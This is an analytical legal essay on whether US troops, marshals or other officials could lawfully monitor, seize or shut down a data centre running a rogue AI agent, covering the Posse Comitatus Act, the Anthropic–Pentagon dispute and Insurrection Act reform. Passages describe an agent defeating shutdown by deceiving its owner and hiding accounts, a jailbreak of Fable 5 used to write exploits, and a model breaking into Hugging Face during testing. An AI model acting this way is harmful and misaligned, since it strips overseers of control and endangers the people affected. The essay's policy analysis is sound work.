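The 2013 regulations bar surveillance of "items" as well as people. That makes it harder to argue that soldiers may watch an AI agent for the police on the grounds that it isn't an individual. In civilian investigations inside the United States, another rule bars the military from doing forensic tests on evidence taken from a suspect, unless the case is linked to the Defense Department.

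An older directive, 5200.27 from 1980, generally forbids collecting or storing information about people and organisations with no military affiliation unless a defence mission requires it, such as protecting military personnel or property. Units must normally destroy what they collect within 90 days, but they may promptly report crimes and threats to life or property to the police. Military intelligence units follow a separate manual. Breaching the directive doesn't automatically breach the Posse Comitatus Act, but a unit that couldn't name the defence mission that required its files would also struggle to show a military purpose in court.

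### Four kinds of data in the example case

Traffic that Cyber Command recorded while defending military networks would be the easiest to share. If the agent broke into an Army hospital's network, the logs might include the addresses of private machines it came through. Cyber Command would have collected those addresses for a military reason, so it could give them to the FBI under section 271. Once the Army's systems were safe, though, it couldn't keep watching an address just because the FBI was interested.

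Logs from a civilian hospital need more care, even if the hospital volunteers them. Cyber Command specialists who read them to advise the staff are helping a victim recover. If they search the same logs for proof of who committed a crime, their work starts to resemble Logan. Material a hospital supplies for this purpose also probably doesn't come from the "normal course" of military operations. The hospital can avoid both problems by sending its own copy to the FBI.

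A cloud company has less freedom to share its customers' files than a hospital has to share its own logs. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, limits what such a company may voluntarily share with any part of the government, but it makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. An AI agent shutting down hospitals might well create such an emergency.

Scanning every server in a region would come closest to what Logan did. If investigators had a copy of the AI agent's files, they could use the same technique and search for matching hash values. The method would fail if the AI agent altered its copies. Most servers also don't make their files public, so an outside scan would find only what each one exposed to the internet. Going further would normally require the owner's consent or a warrant.

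The government could distinguish this scan from *Dreyer* by arguing that Logan was looking for people to prosecute, while the military would be looking for infected machines so their owners could clean them. That argument is reasonable if the results go only to the owners, but the difference almost disappears if they go to the FBI to support warrants. The scan would have a stronger military purpose if it covered only military systems and defence contractors. The 2015 opinion also did not rule out a search around a remote base that covered very few civilian computers, but a scan of a region's commercial servers would cover thousands.

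*Dreyer* does not bar civilians from running the same scan. RoundUp was a police tool, and the violation arose because a Navy investigator used it. The FBI could borrow military software and have its own staff operate it, subject to the usual privacy laws.

Investigators would also want a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With the weights and enough compute, they could run the agent in isolation and study how it behaves. Soldiers could keep a copy found on the Army's own network to study the agent in this way, and tell the FBI what they learned. If soldiers copied the weights from the firm's rented servers because prosecutors wanted them, they would be collecting evidence.

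The FBI might instead seize the copy under a warrant and ask a military laboratory to test it. That would be easier to defend if the agent had also attacked a military system, because the case would have a link to the department. Without that link, the legality of the testing could depend on whether the firm was a suspect or only a victim, which investigators might not know for weeks. FBI staff could do the testing themselves on a borrowed military network.

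### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies that supply AI to the military can also try to limit the military's data collection by contract. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, fell out with the Defense Department over such a limit.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin described how the dispute began. The military's terms for using Claude had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude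 without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

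Hours before Amodei's statement, department spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department was asking only to use the model for "all lawful purposes". According to Zeale, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, said that mass domestic surveillance was already unlawful and that the department would never engage in it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that, after a court ruling in April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

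*Dreyer* supports Michael's claim only in part. If a military unit bought location records and used them to find civilian suspects for the police, it would be investigating crimes, even if the purchase needed no warrant. But if the unit compiled the same records for intelligence purposes, or to track the government's critics, it might not be executing the laws, and the Posse Comitatus Act would then offer little protection. Other laws might still forbid the surveillance, but after *Laird v. Tatum* its targets could have trouble getting a court to hear their case. Amodei's worry about gaps in the law is therefore well founded, at least for this Act.

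The department carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, using two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August Lin struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other by 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for the Secretary to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The lawsuits concern how the government treated Anthropic, so they are unlikely to settle what data the military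 may collect about Americans.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The excerpts OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but for domestic law enforcement only where the Posse Comitatus Act and other relevant laws permit it.

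This clause adds very little to the existing prohibition, because the department can still do everything the Posse Comitatus Act permits. If a president validly invoked the Insurrection Act, soldiers could use OpenAI's models for police work without breaching the clause. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to surveillance and autonomous weapons law as it stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen those limits, but it doesn't claim this for the Posse Comitatus Act. If the Office of Legal Counsel adopted a broader view of what that Act allows, as it did for arrests in August 2026, the department could argue that the contract allowed more too.

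Under stronger wording that OpenAI added on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons. The department understands this to cover deliberate tracking with purchased personal data, which was Amodei's main example. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement.

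The word "intentionally" still leaves a gap. Logan was supposedly looking for sailors, but his search included civilians because he didn't limit it. Officials using OpenAI's models to scan a region for a rogue agent could similarly say they were looking for software and collected people's data only by accident. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, so the promise about intelligence agencies might not cover it.

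OpenAI says it relies on more than the wording. It runs the models in its own cloud with its own safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved, which it says lets it check that nobody crosses its limits. Lin found that Anthropic had no comparable view of the department's work. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had been given no proof that OpenAI's limits would hold, and outsiders can't inspect classified use.

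OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the agreement. That may have become harder in June. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo that month barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. A company that discovered soldiers using its model to search civilian servers for the police might therefore need the government's permission to switch the model off.

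## Could troops seize or shut down a data centre?

To close the data centre in the example case, officials need legal power to seize or shut down a private facility. They also need an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act if they want to use soldiers. A warrant provides the legal power but not the exception. An Insurrection Act proclamation usually allows the use of soldiers without giving officials any power over the facility itself.

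### The steel seizure case

The leading case on seizing private businesses, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, involved no soldiers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to go on managing the mills for the government. The companies sued, and eight weeks after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman.

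Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Government lawyers had pointed to Truman's role as commander in chief, but Black answered that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president went against Congress's will. He also noted that Congress had forbidden presidents to use the army to execute the general laws without express authority. A president who sent soldiers into a data centre without a statute would therefore start with a weak legal case, because Congress has restricted the use of troops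 even if it has passed no law about the building itself.

The government could still distinguish the case. Truman wanted to run an industry for months, while a president facing the agent might want to close one building for a few days. Truman had also bypassed procedures that Congress had written for labour disputes. Justice Tom Clark voted against him for that reason, but would have accepted some emergency power if Congress had not legislated on the matter. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. So a president might have a stronger case than Truman if no statute covered the problem, but Congress has passed several laws on emergency control of private property.

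### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, once included a power to requisition property. Truman's lawyers admitted he hadn't met its conditions. Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A 1948 law on military conscription still lets a president take over a plant that refuses to fill military orders, but only to produce what the armed forces ordered.

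The surviving powers cover contracts and supply. The president can put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Presidents routinely use the first power but have barely used allocation since the Korean War.

A government lawyer could try to use allocation to force a shutdown. The president would order the data centre to give its capacity to federal investigators or to hospitals rebuilding their systems, which would push the agent off its rented servers. The stated purpose would fit the Act fairly well, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, including computer systems (Mehra, *Executive Orders on AI*, 2025).

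A Defense Production Act order would be open to challenge because the government's real aim would be to evict a customer, not to obtain computing. Mehra argues from the Act's text and history that Congress wrote it to secure supplies, and that President Biden went too far when he used it to make AI companies report on their models. Her objection is stronger against an order to evict a customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a president must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That would be hard to show for one building's spare servers. Rozenshtein adds that courts distrust claims of vast power based on vague wording.

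The Act would be more useful for helping victims. The president could give priority to a hospital's order for replacement machines, for instance.

Even these powers may soon lapse. The Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate's text (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). President Trump signed the law on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). No further extension was known as of 5 December. When the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts but could arguably keep placing priority orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority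 orders only in a declared national emergency, disaster or public health emergency.

### Economic sanctions and wartime communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US sanctions, lets a president block the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. If a foreign gang rented the servers, the president could freeze its interest in them, and the data centre would have to stop serving it.

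The agent in the example case has no known foreign backer. Some of the data centre's other customers may be foreign, but that doesn't make the agent a foreign threat. This law allows outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The Supreme Court also rejected a broad reading of the law in early 2026, when it struck down the core of the tariffs that Trump had based on it.

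Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more promising because it allows closures. The president may close facilities for "wire communication", put them under government control or remove their equipment. But he must first proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States. A proclamation of "public peril" or another national emergency lets him do this only to radio stations and certain devices that emit radio signals.

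If war threatened, the data centre's network lines would probably count as wire communication. It's less clear that the servers would, since they mostly compute. Closing the lines would disconnect the agent but leave it running, and would also disconnect every other customer.

Section 606 also makes it a crime to obstruct communications by physical force or threats of force while the country is at war, and expressly lets the president send troops to prevent this. That would support using troops to protect a data centre from saboteurs in wartime, but not to close one in peacetime.

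None of these statutes gives a president firm legal authority to shut down an American company's computers when no foreign power is involved. Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies would need new legislation to restrict dangerous models before an emergency.

### Warrants and injunctions

Ordinary criminal procedure offers a stronger basis for seizing servers. A federal judge can issue a warrant to seize property used to commit a crime. Servers used to break into hospitals and send fake invoices fit that description, so FBI agents or marshals could take them away or disconnect them. If the data centre's staff refused to open the door, the officers could force it.

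The weak point of relying on a warrant is that it requires evidence of a crime. The main federal hacking offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the agent's owners may not have known what it was doing. Investigators would at first have good reason to suspect a person, which is enough for a warrant, but that reason would weaken as the evidence pointed to software acting alone. The FBI could strengthen its case by telling the firm in writing what the agent was doing, because anyone who knowingly kept it running after that would be much easier to accuse of a crime.

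A warrant must also describe what officers may take. The machines the firm rents would be easy to identify. Officers would need separate justification to take other customers' machines, so a warrant for the firm's servers wouldn't let them switch off the whole building.

An injunction can go further, because a judge can order a company to act. The Justice Department can seek one to stop a continuing fraud, though it would face the same question about intent. A hospital could avoid that question by suing the firm for interfering with the hospital's computers, since some civil claims don't depend on criminal intent. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.

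A judge can also order third parties to help law enforcement. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge order a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. But Rozenshtein notes that in a dispute over unlocking an iPhone, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help investigators in a way Congress hadn't authorised. Ordering a data centre to disconnect a customer is closer to the telephone case, because data centres already disconnect customers who don't pay.

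### Emergencies and compensation

The Fourth Amendment usually requires a warrant, but officers may enter without one when a delay would endanger life. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters could enter a burning furniture store and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause without a warrant, but that investigators who came back weeks later needed one.

Under that reasoning, an officer who believed the agent was about to disable a ward's ventilators could enter the data centre and pull the network cable, but couldn't stay to copy drives. The Court has mostly dealt with dangers on the premises, and these patients would be in another building, perhaps in another state, but the need to act would be just as great. A prosecutor would have to explain why nobody phoned a judge for a warrant, because in *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013) the Court treated the availability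 of quick warrants as a reason to doubt that an emergency excused the lack of one.

Like a warrant, this exception gives soldiers no permission under the Posse Comitatus Act.

The government may also owe the owner compensation under the Fifth Amendment. After federal officials took over a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the owner was entitled to compensation. If the government occupied the data centre and ran its own work there, it would probably have to pay too.

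The government may not owe compensation when troops act to stop a danger. In *National Board of YMCA v. United States* (1969), rioters in the Panama Canal Zone damaged two buildings where American troops had taken shelter. The Court denied compensation, largely because the troops had been defending the buildings. Courts have also denied compensation to innocent owners whose goods lost their value while prosecutors held them as evidence. An uninvolved data centre customer whose servers the FBI took by mistake could therefore go unpaid.

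Compensating the owner wouldn't make an unauthorised seizure lawful. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court noted doubts about whether owners could recover money when officials took their property unlawfully, which was one reason for it to step in before the case had run its full course. A company facing soldiers who had no legal authority would have the same reason to seek an injunction immediately.

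### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government showed that it could get powerful models off the market in an evening without troops, a warrant or a judge. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest models at the time. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, including its own foreign employees, wherever they were. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), it had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

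The department didn't publish the order's legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source. Under that law, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never applied one so broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the licence requirement as covering exports, re-exports and transfers within a country.

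Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but incomplete. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so it fits well when a foreign employee receives the model's weights, but poorly when a foreign customer types questions to a model on an American server. The House had passed a separate bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't. The government could still argue that some answers, such as working attack code, were controlled technology, but it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them.

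Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could also find them.

No court settled any of this. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and give the government access to new models before release. It also added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The department kept the right to reimpose controls and set no criteria for doing so.

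A similar letter would do little in the example case. Anthropic ran the models on systems it controlled and immediately obeyed the order, which carried criminal penalties. The developer in the example case cannot shut the agent off. The firm could comply by barring foreigners from its offices while the agent carried on. Export law controls who may receive a technology, and an agent that breaks into American hospitals from an American building may never have to leave the country.

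### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a power designed for shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

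A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider the order within 48 hours and could challenge it in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend it. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators.

The bill would answer the first question, about legal power, for the biggest companies, but it would probably miss the example case. It applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The model might qualify, but the mid-sized firm running the agent almost certainly wouldn't. The developer could receive an order it couldn't carry out. The Secretary could widen the definitions by rule, but would have to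 do so before the emergency.

The definition of an incident also excludes events during "structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the Secretary had no power to act. The better answer is that an event no longer counts as testing when the model attacks an outsider, but the bill's wording leaves this open to dispute.

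The "AI Kill Switch" bill doesn't mention the armed forces. If a company ignored an order, the Secretary could fine it or ask the Attorney General to sue. Soldiers would need separate authority to enter a data centre. The House hadn't passed the bill by 6 August, when Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass it in 2026, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

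### Why officials can't count on cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues place cutting off the electricity last in an escalating series of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise, though it looks like the simplest option if companies won't or can't stop the agent.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the agent | Developer or the firm using it | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
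| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre | One missed connection may be enough for the agent, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
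| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent moves abroad |

These failures could easily occur together. An agent could defeat several steps at once by deceiving its owner, hiding its accounts and compromising the operator's systems, and a capable agent would have reason to try.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know which building to target, and the data centre might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. It would also be unclear who could order the cut and who would have to obey. They consider a court order to the data centre operator, at the fourth step, the realistic route to a shutdown, although getting one would take time.

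The Secretary of Energy has a power that comes closer than most to allowing a federal shutdown of the data centre. Since 2015, the Secretary has been able to give utilities emergency orders without notice or a hearing once the president identifies a grid security emergency in writing. The agent has broken into utilities, so the Secretary could argue that disconnecting its data centre would protect the grid. But the orders must protect or restore the electricity system, so harm to hospitals alone wouldn't justify one. For a cyberattack, the statute also requires a "malicious act", a term that doesn't clearly fit software acting without human direction.

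Soldiers could physically cut a data centre's grid connection in minutes, but the generators and batteries are usually on site, so someone would still have to go in to shut them off.

### Three teams at the door

Suppose investigators have found the data centre, the operator won't cooperate, and no foreign attacker or federal system is involved. The table compares three teams officials might send.

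| Action | Marshals with a warrant, military technicians advising | Soldiers alone, with no proclamation | Soldiers after a valid Insurrection Act proclamation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force their way in | Yes | No | With a warrant, or in an emergency |
| Take the firm's rented servers | Yes, if marshals do the taking | No | With a warrant |
| Switch off the whole building | Only with a further court order, or if the emergency demands it | No | The same as for marshals |
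| Search other customers' files | Only if a warrant covers them | No | The same as for marshals |
| Arrest someone who blocks the way | Marshals may | No | Yes, with good grounds |

Federal law lets an officer, such as a marshal, bring helpers to carry out a warrant, as long as the officer is present and taking part. Congress also allows the military to give expert advice, so a military engineer could stand in the server hall and explain which line to disconnect first, before the AI agent has time to react.

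The military engineer shouldn't pull the cable. The law on helpers doesn't mention the military, so it isn't an express exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, and Defense Department rules bar troops from taking direct part in a seizure. Officials should bring a civilian technician or FBI specialist to help the marshal disconnect it. If nobody else had the skill and a patient's life depended on the next few minutes, a judge might be forgiving, but the engineer would be relying on the judge's sympathy.

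A team made up only of soldiers would have the weakest legal position, even if it did exactly the same work. Forcing entry and seizing servers to stop computer crime is law enforcement under any of the Wounded Knee tests. Neither a warrant nor a threat to life at a distant hospital would change that. Immediate response authority wouldn't help either, because it doesn't let troops use compulsory power over civilians.

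Different facts could change the answer. Soldiers could help evacuate the data centre if the agent had disabled the building's fire controls and local officials asked for help. If the servers were attacking a military network, the government could claim a military purpose, though blocking the traffic would be easier to justify than forcing entry. A data centre on an Army base would raise different questions about who controls the land.

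Guard members under a governor's command could lawfully do more than regular troops, because the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't cover them. Some governors also have powers that the president lacks. California's emergency law, for example, lets the governor commandeer private property and pay for its use. Closing a business would stretch that power, and a court could review the decision, as the Supreme Court did when the governor of Texas sent troops into the oil fields. Colgan and colleagues are doubtful about state powers too. Still, a president who wanted soldiers at a data centre quickly might do best to ask that state's governor to send the Guard.

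A valid Insurrection Act proclamation would remove the Posse Comitatus Act problem, and soldiers could then break down the door, seize the servers named in a warrant and arrest people who resisted. Sending a marshal with them would be wise, because federal warrants go to officers with authority to carry them out, and a defence lawyer might argue that an infantry captain lacks that authority.

Switching off the whole building would be the hardest step to justify legally. The president's lawyers could argue that Congress authorised the closure through section 253's broad wording, which would put it in Jackson's strongest category. A judge might accept that for a short closure while people were fighting outside. The argument would be much weaker once the fighting stopped and soldiers were keeping hundreds of unrelated customers offline.

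A proclamation would also need a basis beyond the agent's thefts, since the Act probably doesn't cover software acting alone. Soldiers would be most useful, and the Act would most clearly apply, if armed people were holding the building against the marshals. The soldiers could clear the entrance so that the marshals could go in under their existing warrant.

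## How should the law be changed?

From October 2006 to January 2008, the Insurrection Act contained a trigger that might have covered some AI emergencies. Congress added it after Hurricane Katrina and repealed it after state governors objected. Most proposals since then would narrow the president's power.

### The 2006 amendment

According to *The Presidential Intervention Principle* (Bahar, 2014), states desperately needed federal help during Katrina but resisted even asking for it. In 2006 Congress let the president use troops, without a state's request or consent, to restore public order disrupted by a natural disaster, an epidemic, a terrorist attack "or other condition". All fifty governors opposed the law.

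The phrase "other condition" was broad enough to include an AI system that brought down a power grid. But the president also had to determine that there was more violence than the state could control. If looting spread during an AI-caused blackout, a president could have sent troops over the governor's objection. The agent in the example case takes money quietly, so even this law wouldn't have allowed soldiers to enter the data centre.

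Another change from the same period survived. After many members concluded that the military had failed in its response to Katrina, Congress updated section 502(f) of Title 32, which President Trump later used for the Washington deployment (Mirasola 2025, *Domestic Military Deployments After Trump*). That change may have lasted because governors can refuse requests under the section. An AI trigger that lets a president decide alone that a state has lost control would probably face the same opposition from governors.

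### Bills and proposals since June 2020

On 1 June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, President Trump threatened to send the military into cities that didn't end the unrest. A week later Representative Ilhan Omar introduced the *Curtailing Insurrection act Violations of Individuals' Liberties Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), or CIVIL Act. The bill would have required the president, the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General to certify to Congress, before any use of troops, that the state had asked for help or was unable or unwilling to act. The authority to use troops would have ended after 14 days unless Congress extended it.

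The bill also removed the words "the President considers" from the trigger in section 252. The Office of Rep. Omar explained that this would let courts decide whether the trigger's conditions existed. *Deference Due?* (Braver, 2026) argues that this phrase is the only textual basis for deferring to a president under any of the Act's four triggers. Congress rejected deferential language in 1792, put an early version of the phrase into this trigger in 1861, and left it out of the two triggers it added in 1871. If Braver is right, deleting these three words would achieve much of what a new clause on court review would.

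The bill's timetable had a serious flaw because opponents could have ended a justified deployment by doing nothing. The president's authority would have lapsed after day 14, but a House committee could have waited until day 21 to release the resolution needed to extend it.

Adam Schiff, then a member of the House, introduced a separate bill in 2020 to strengthen the Posse Comitatus Act. It would have applied the Act to all the armed services, stopped presidents from using section 502(f) to avoid it, and kept unlawfully gathered evidence out of legal proceedings. Congress has enacted only the first of these changes, in 2021.

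In a 2022 Brennan Center proposal, Goitein and Nunn called for replacing the Insurrection Act entirely. They were thinking mainly of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The attack met the Act's conditions, so a president could have delayed Congress's count of the electoral votes by sending troops to close the building, supposedly to keep the peace.

Their version would end a deployment after seven days unless Congress approved it. They chose a short limit because the average deployment under the Act over the previous sixty years had lasted eight to eleven days, so a president could finish an improper deployment before a later deadline. Any member of Congress could force a vote, and senators couldn't filibuster.

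In 2024 ten lawyers and former officials from both parties agreed on more modest changes in the American Law Institute's *Principles for Insurrection Act Reform*. The group included Michael Mukasey, attorney general under George W. Bush, and Jeh Johnson, secretary of homeland security under Barack Obama. They wanted Congress to remove antiquated terms such as "combinations" and to bar deployments longer than 30 days without its approval. When President Trump threatened to invoke the Act, the group's co-chairs republished their case for reform in Executive Functions' *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act*.

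Senator Richard Blumenthal and 19 colleagues, none of them Republicans, introduced the *Insurrection Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 12 June 2025, five days after the Los Angeles call-up. The bill closely follows the Brennan Center's plan and will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Congress made its 2006, 2008 and 2021 changes in annual defence acts, so a future one is probably the most likely way to pass a larger reform.

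| Feature | CIVIL Act | Goitein and Nunn | American Law Institute | 2025 Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Keeps most of the present terms, but limits the obstruction clause in section 253 to civil rights laws | Insurrection, severe violence, or obstruction of law with serious effects | Drops antiquated terms; violence must overwhelm federal, state and local authorities | Close to Goitein and Nunn's |
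| State consent | Needed for an insurrection against the state; otherwise officials certify that the state can't or won't act | Needed for an insurrection against a state; not needed for violence the state fails to address | President must consult the governor | Needed for an insurrection against a state or local government, and for violence |
| Time limit | 14 days | 7 days | At most 30 days | 7 days |
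| Extension by Congress | For as long as Congress chooses | 14 days at a time | After a fast-track vote | 14 days at a time |
| New clause on court review | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limits on troops | No searches or arrests by active-duty troops without express authority | No martial law; domestic rules on force | None proposed | Domestic rules on force; must obey federal law and, where consistent with it, state law |

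The domestic rules on force are stricter than the rules for combat abroad. They are based on self-defence and law enforcement, and under them commanders can't declare a group hostile and attack it on sight.

The sharpest disagreement is over court review. The American Law Institute group opposed adding a clause on it because courts could already hear some claims and the Supreme Court would defer heavily to the president anyway. Goitein and Nunn would let judges decide whether "substantial evidence" supported the president's decision, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as enough. Appeals would go straight to the Supreme Court.

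The long litigation over the Los Angeles deployment strengthens the argument for a clause that sets a written standard of review and allows a direct appeal, because courts would probably reach a final answer sooner. Judges applying that standard would still defer to the president on the facts, so they could rarely second-guess a report on how fast an AI agent was spreading.

### What a better Insurrection Act would leave out

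Mirasola agrees with many of these changes but thinks they miss too much, because a president could avoid even a well-drafted Insurrection Act by using state-controlled Guard units, the support statutes or claims of constitutional power. He describes how a president could, without invoking the Act, ask governors for Guard members under section 502(f) and have the Marshals Service deputise them to enforce federal law.

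Goitein and Nunn would prohibit using section 502(f) to put down unrest or enforce obstructed laws, as well as deployments for those purposes based only on the president's constitutional power. Schiff's bill and Protect Democracy's *How to reform domestic deployment authorities* (2024) also aimed to close gaps in the rules on the Guard. The American Law Institute group didn't address the Guard gap, and the 2025 bill's rules on triggers, powers and time limits wouldn't close it.

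Recent writers want Congress to go further:

- McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, proposes one modern statute with enforceable limits and court review, in place of the present collection of laws.
- Braver (2026), in *Eliminating the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Triggers and Deference*, wants Congress to remove the obstruction trigger, end deference by the courts and limit the protective power.
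- Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress on 20 November to use its opportunity to start limiting emergency powers generally.

McCord's single statute would simplify legal advice in AI incidents. At present, a lawyer advising Cyber Command has to work through the Posse Comitatus Act, the support statutes, the Insurrection Act and several directives, which might lead to different answers. But a loose phrase in a single statute could widen every power at once.

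Braver proposes removing the obstruction trigger, the clause that a president could most easily stretch to cover an AI incident. Removing it would also affect cases in which people use an AI system to obstruct federal law without causing an insurrection. The 2025 bill keeps an obstruction trigger but attaches conditions to it.

A proposal from 2020 would help more with computer networks. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 6 (Part Two)* asked Congress to define "executing the laws" and "military purpose". Most of the hard questions in the example case depend on what those terms mean. Congress could provide, for instance, that deleting harmful software with the owner's consent isn't executing the laws, but that copying files for prosecutors is.

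Reformers also want penalties that don't depend on the Justice Department prosecuting its own government. The lack of meaningful enforcement is a main theme of the Brennan Center for Justice's *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement*. Like Schiff, the Center supports excluding evidence that troops gather illegally. Mirasola would also have Congress use spending laws to forbid the military to spend money on unauthorised police work. He argues that plaintiffs could then more easily claim that officials had exceeded their powers, and that a president's immunity from prosecution would matter less.

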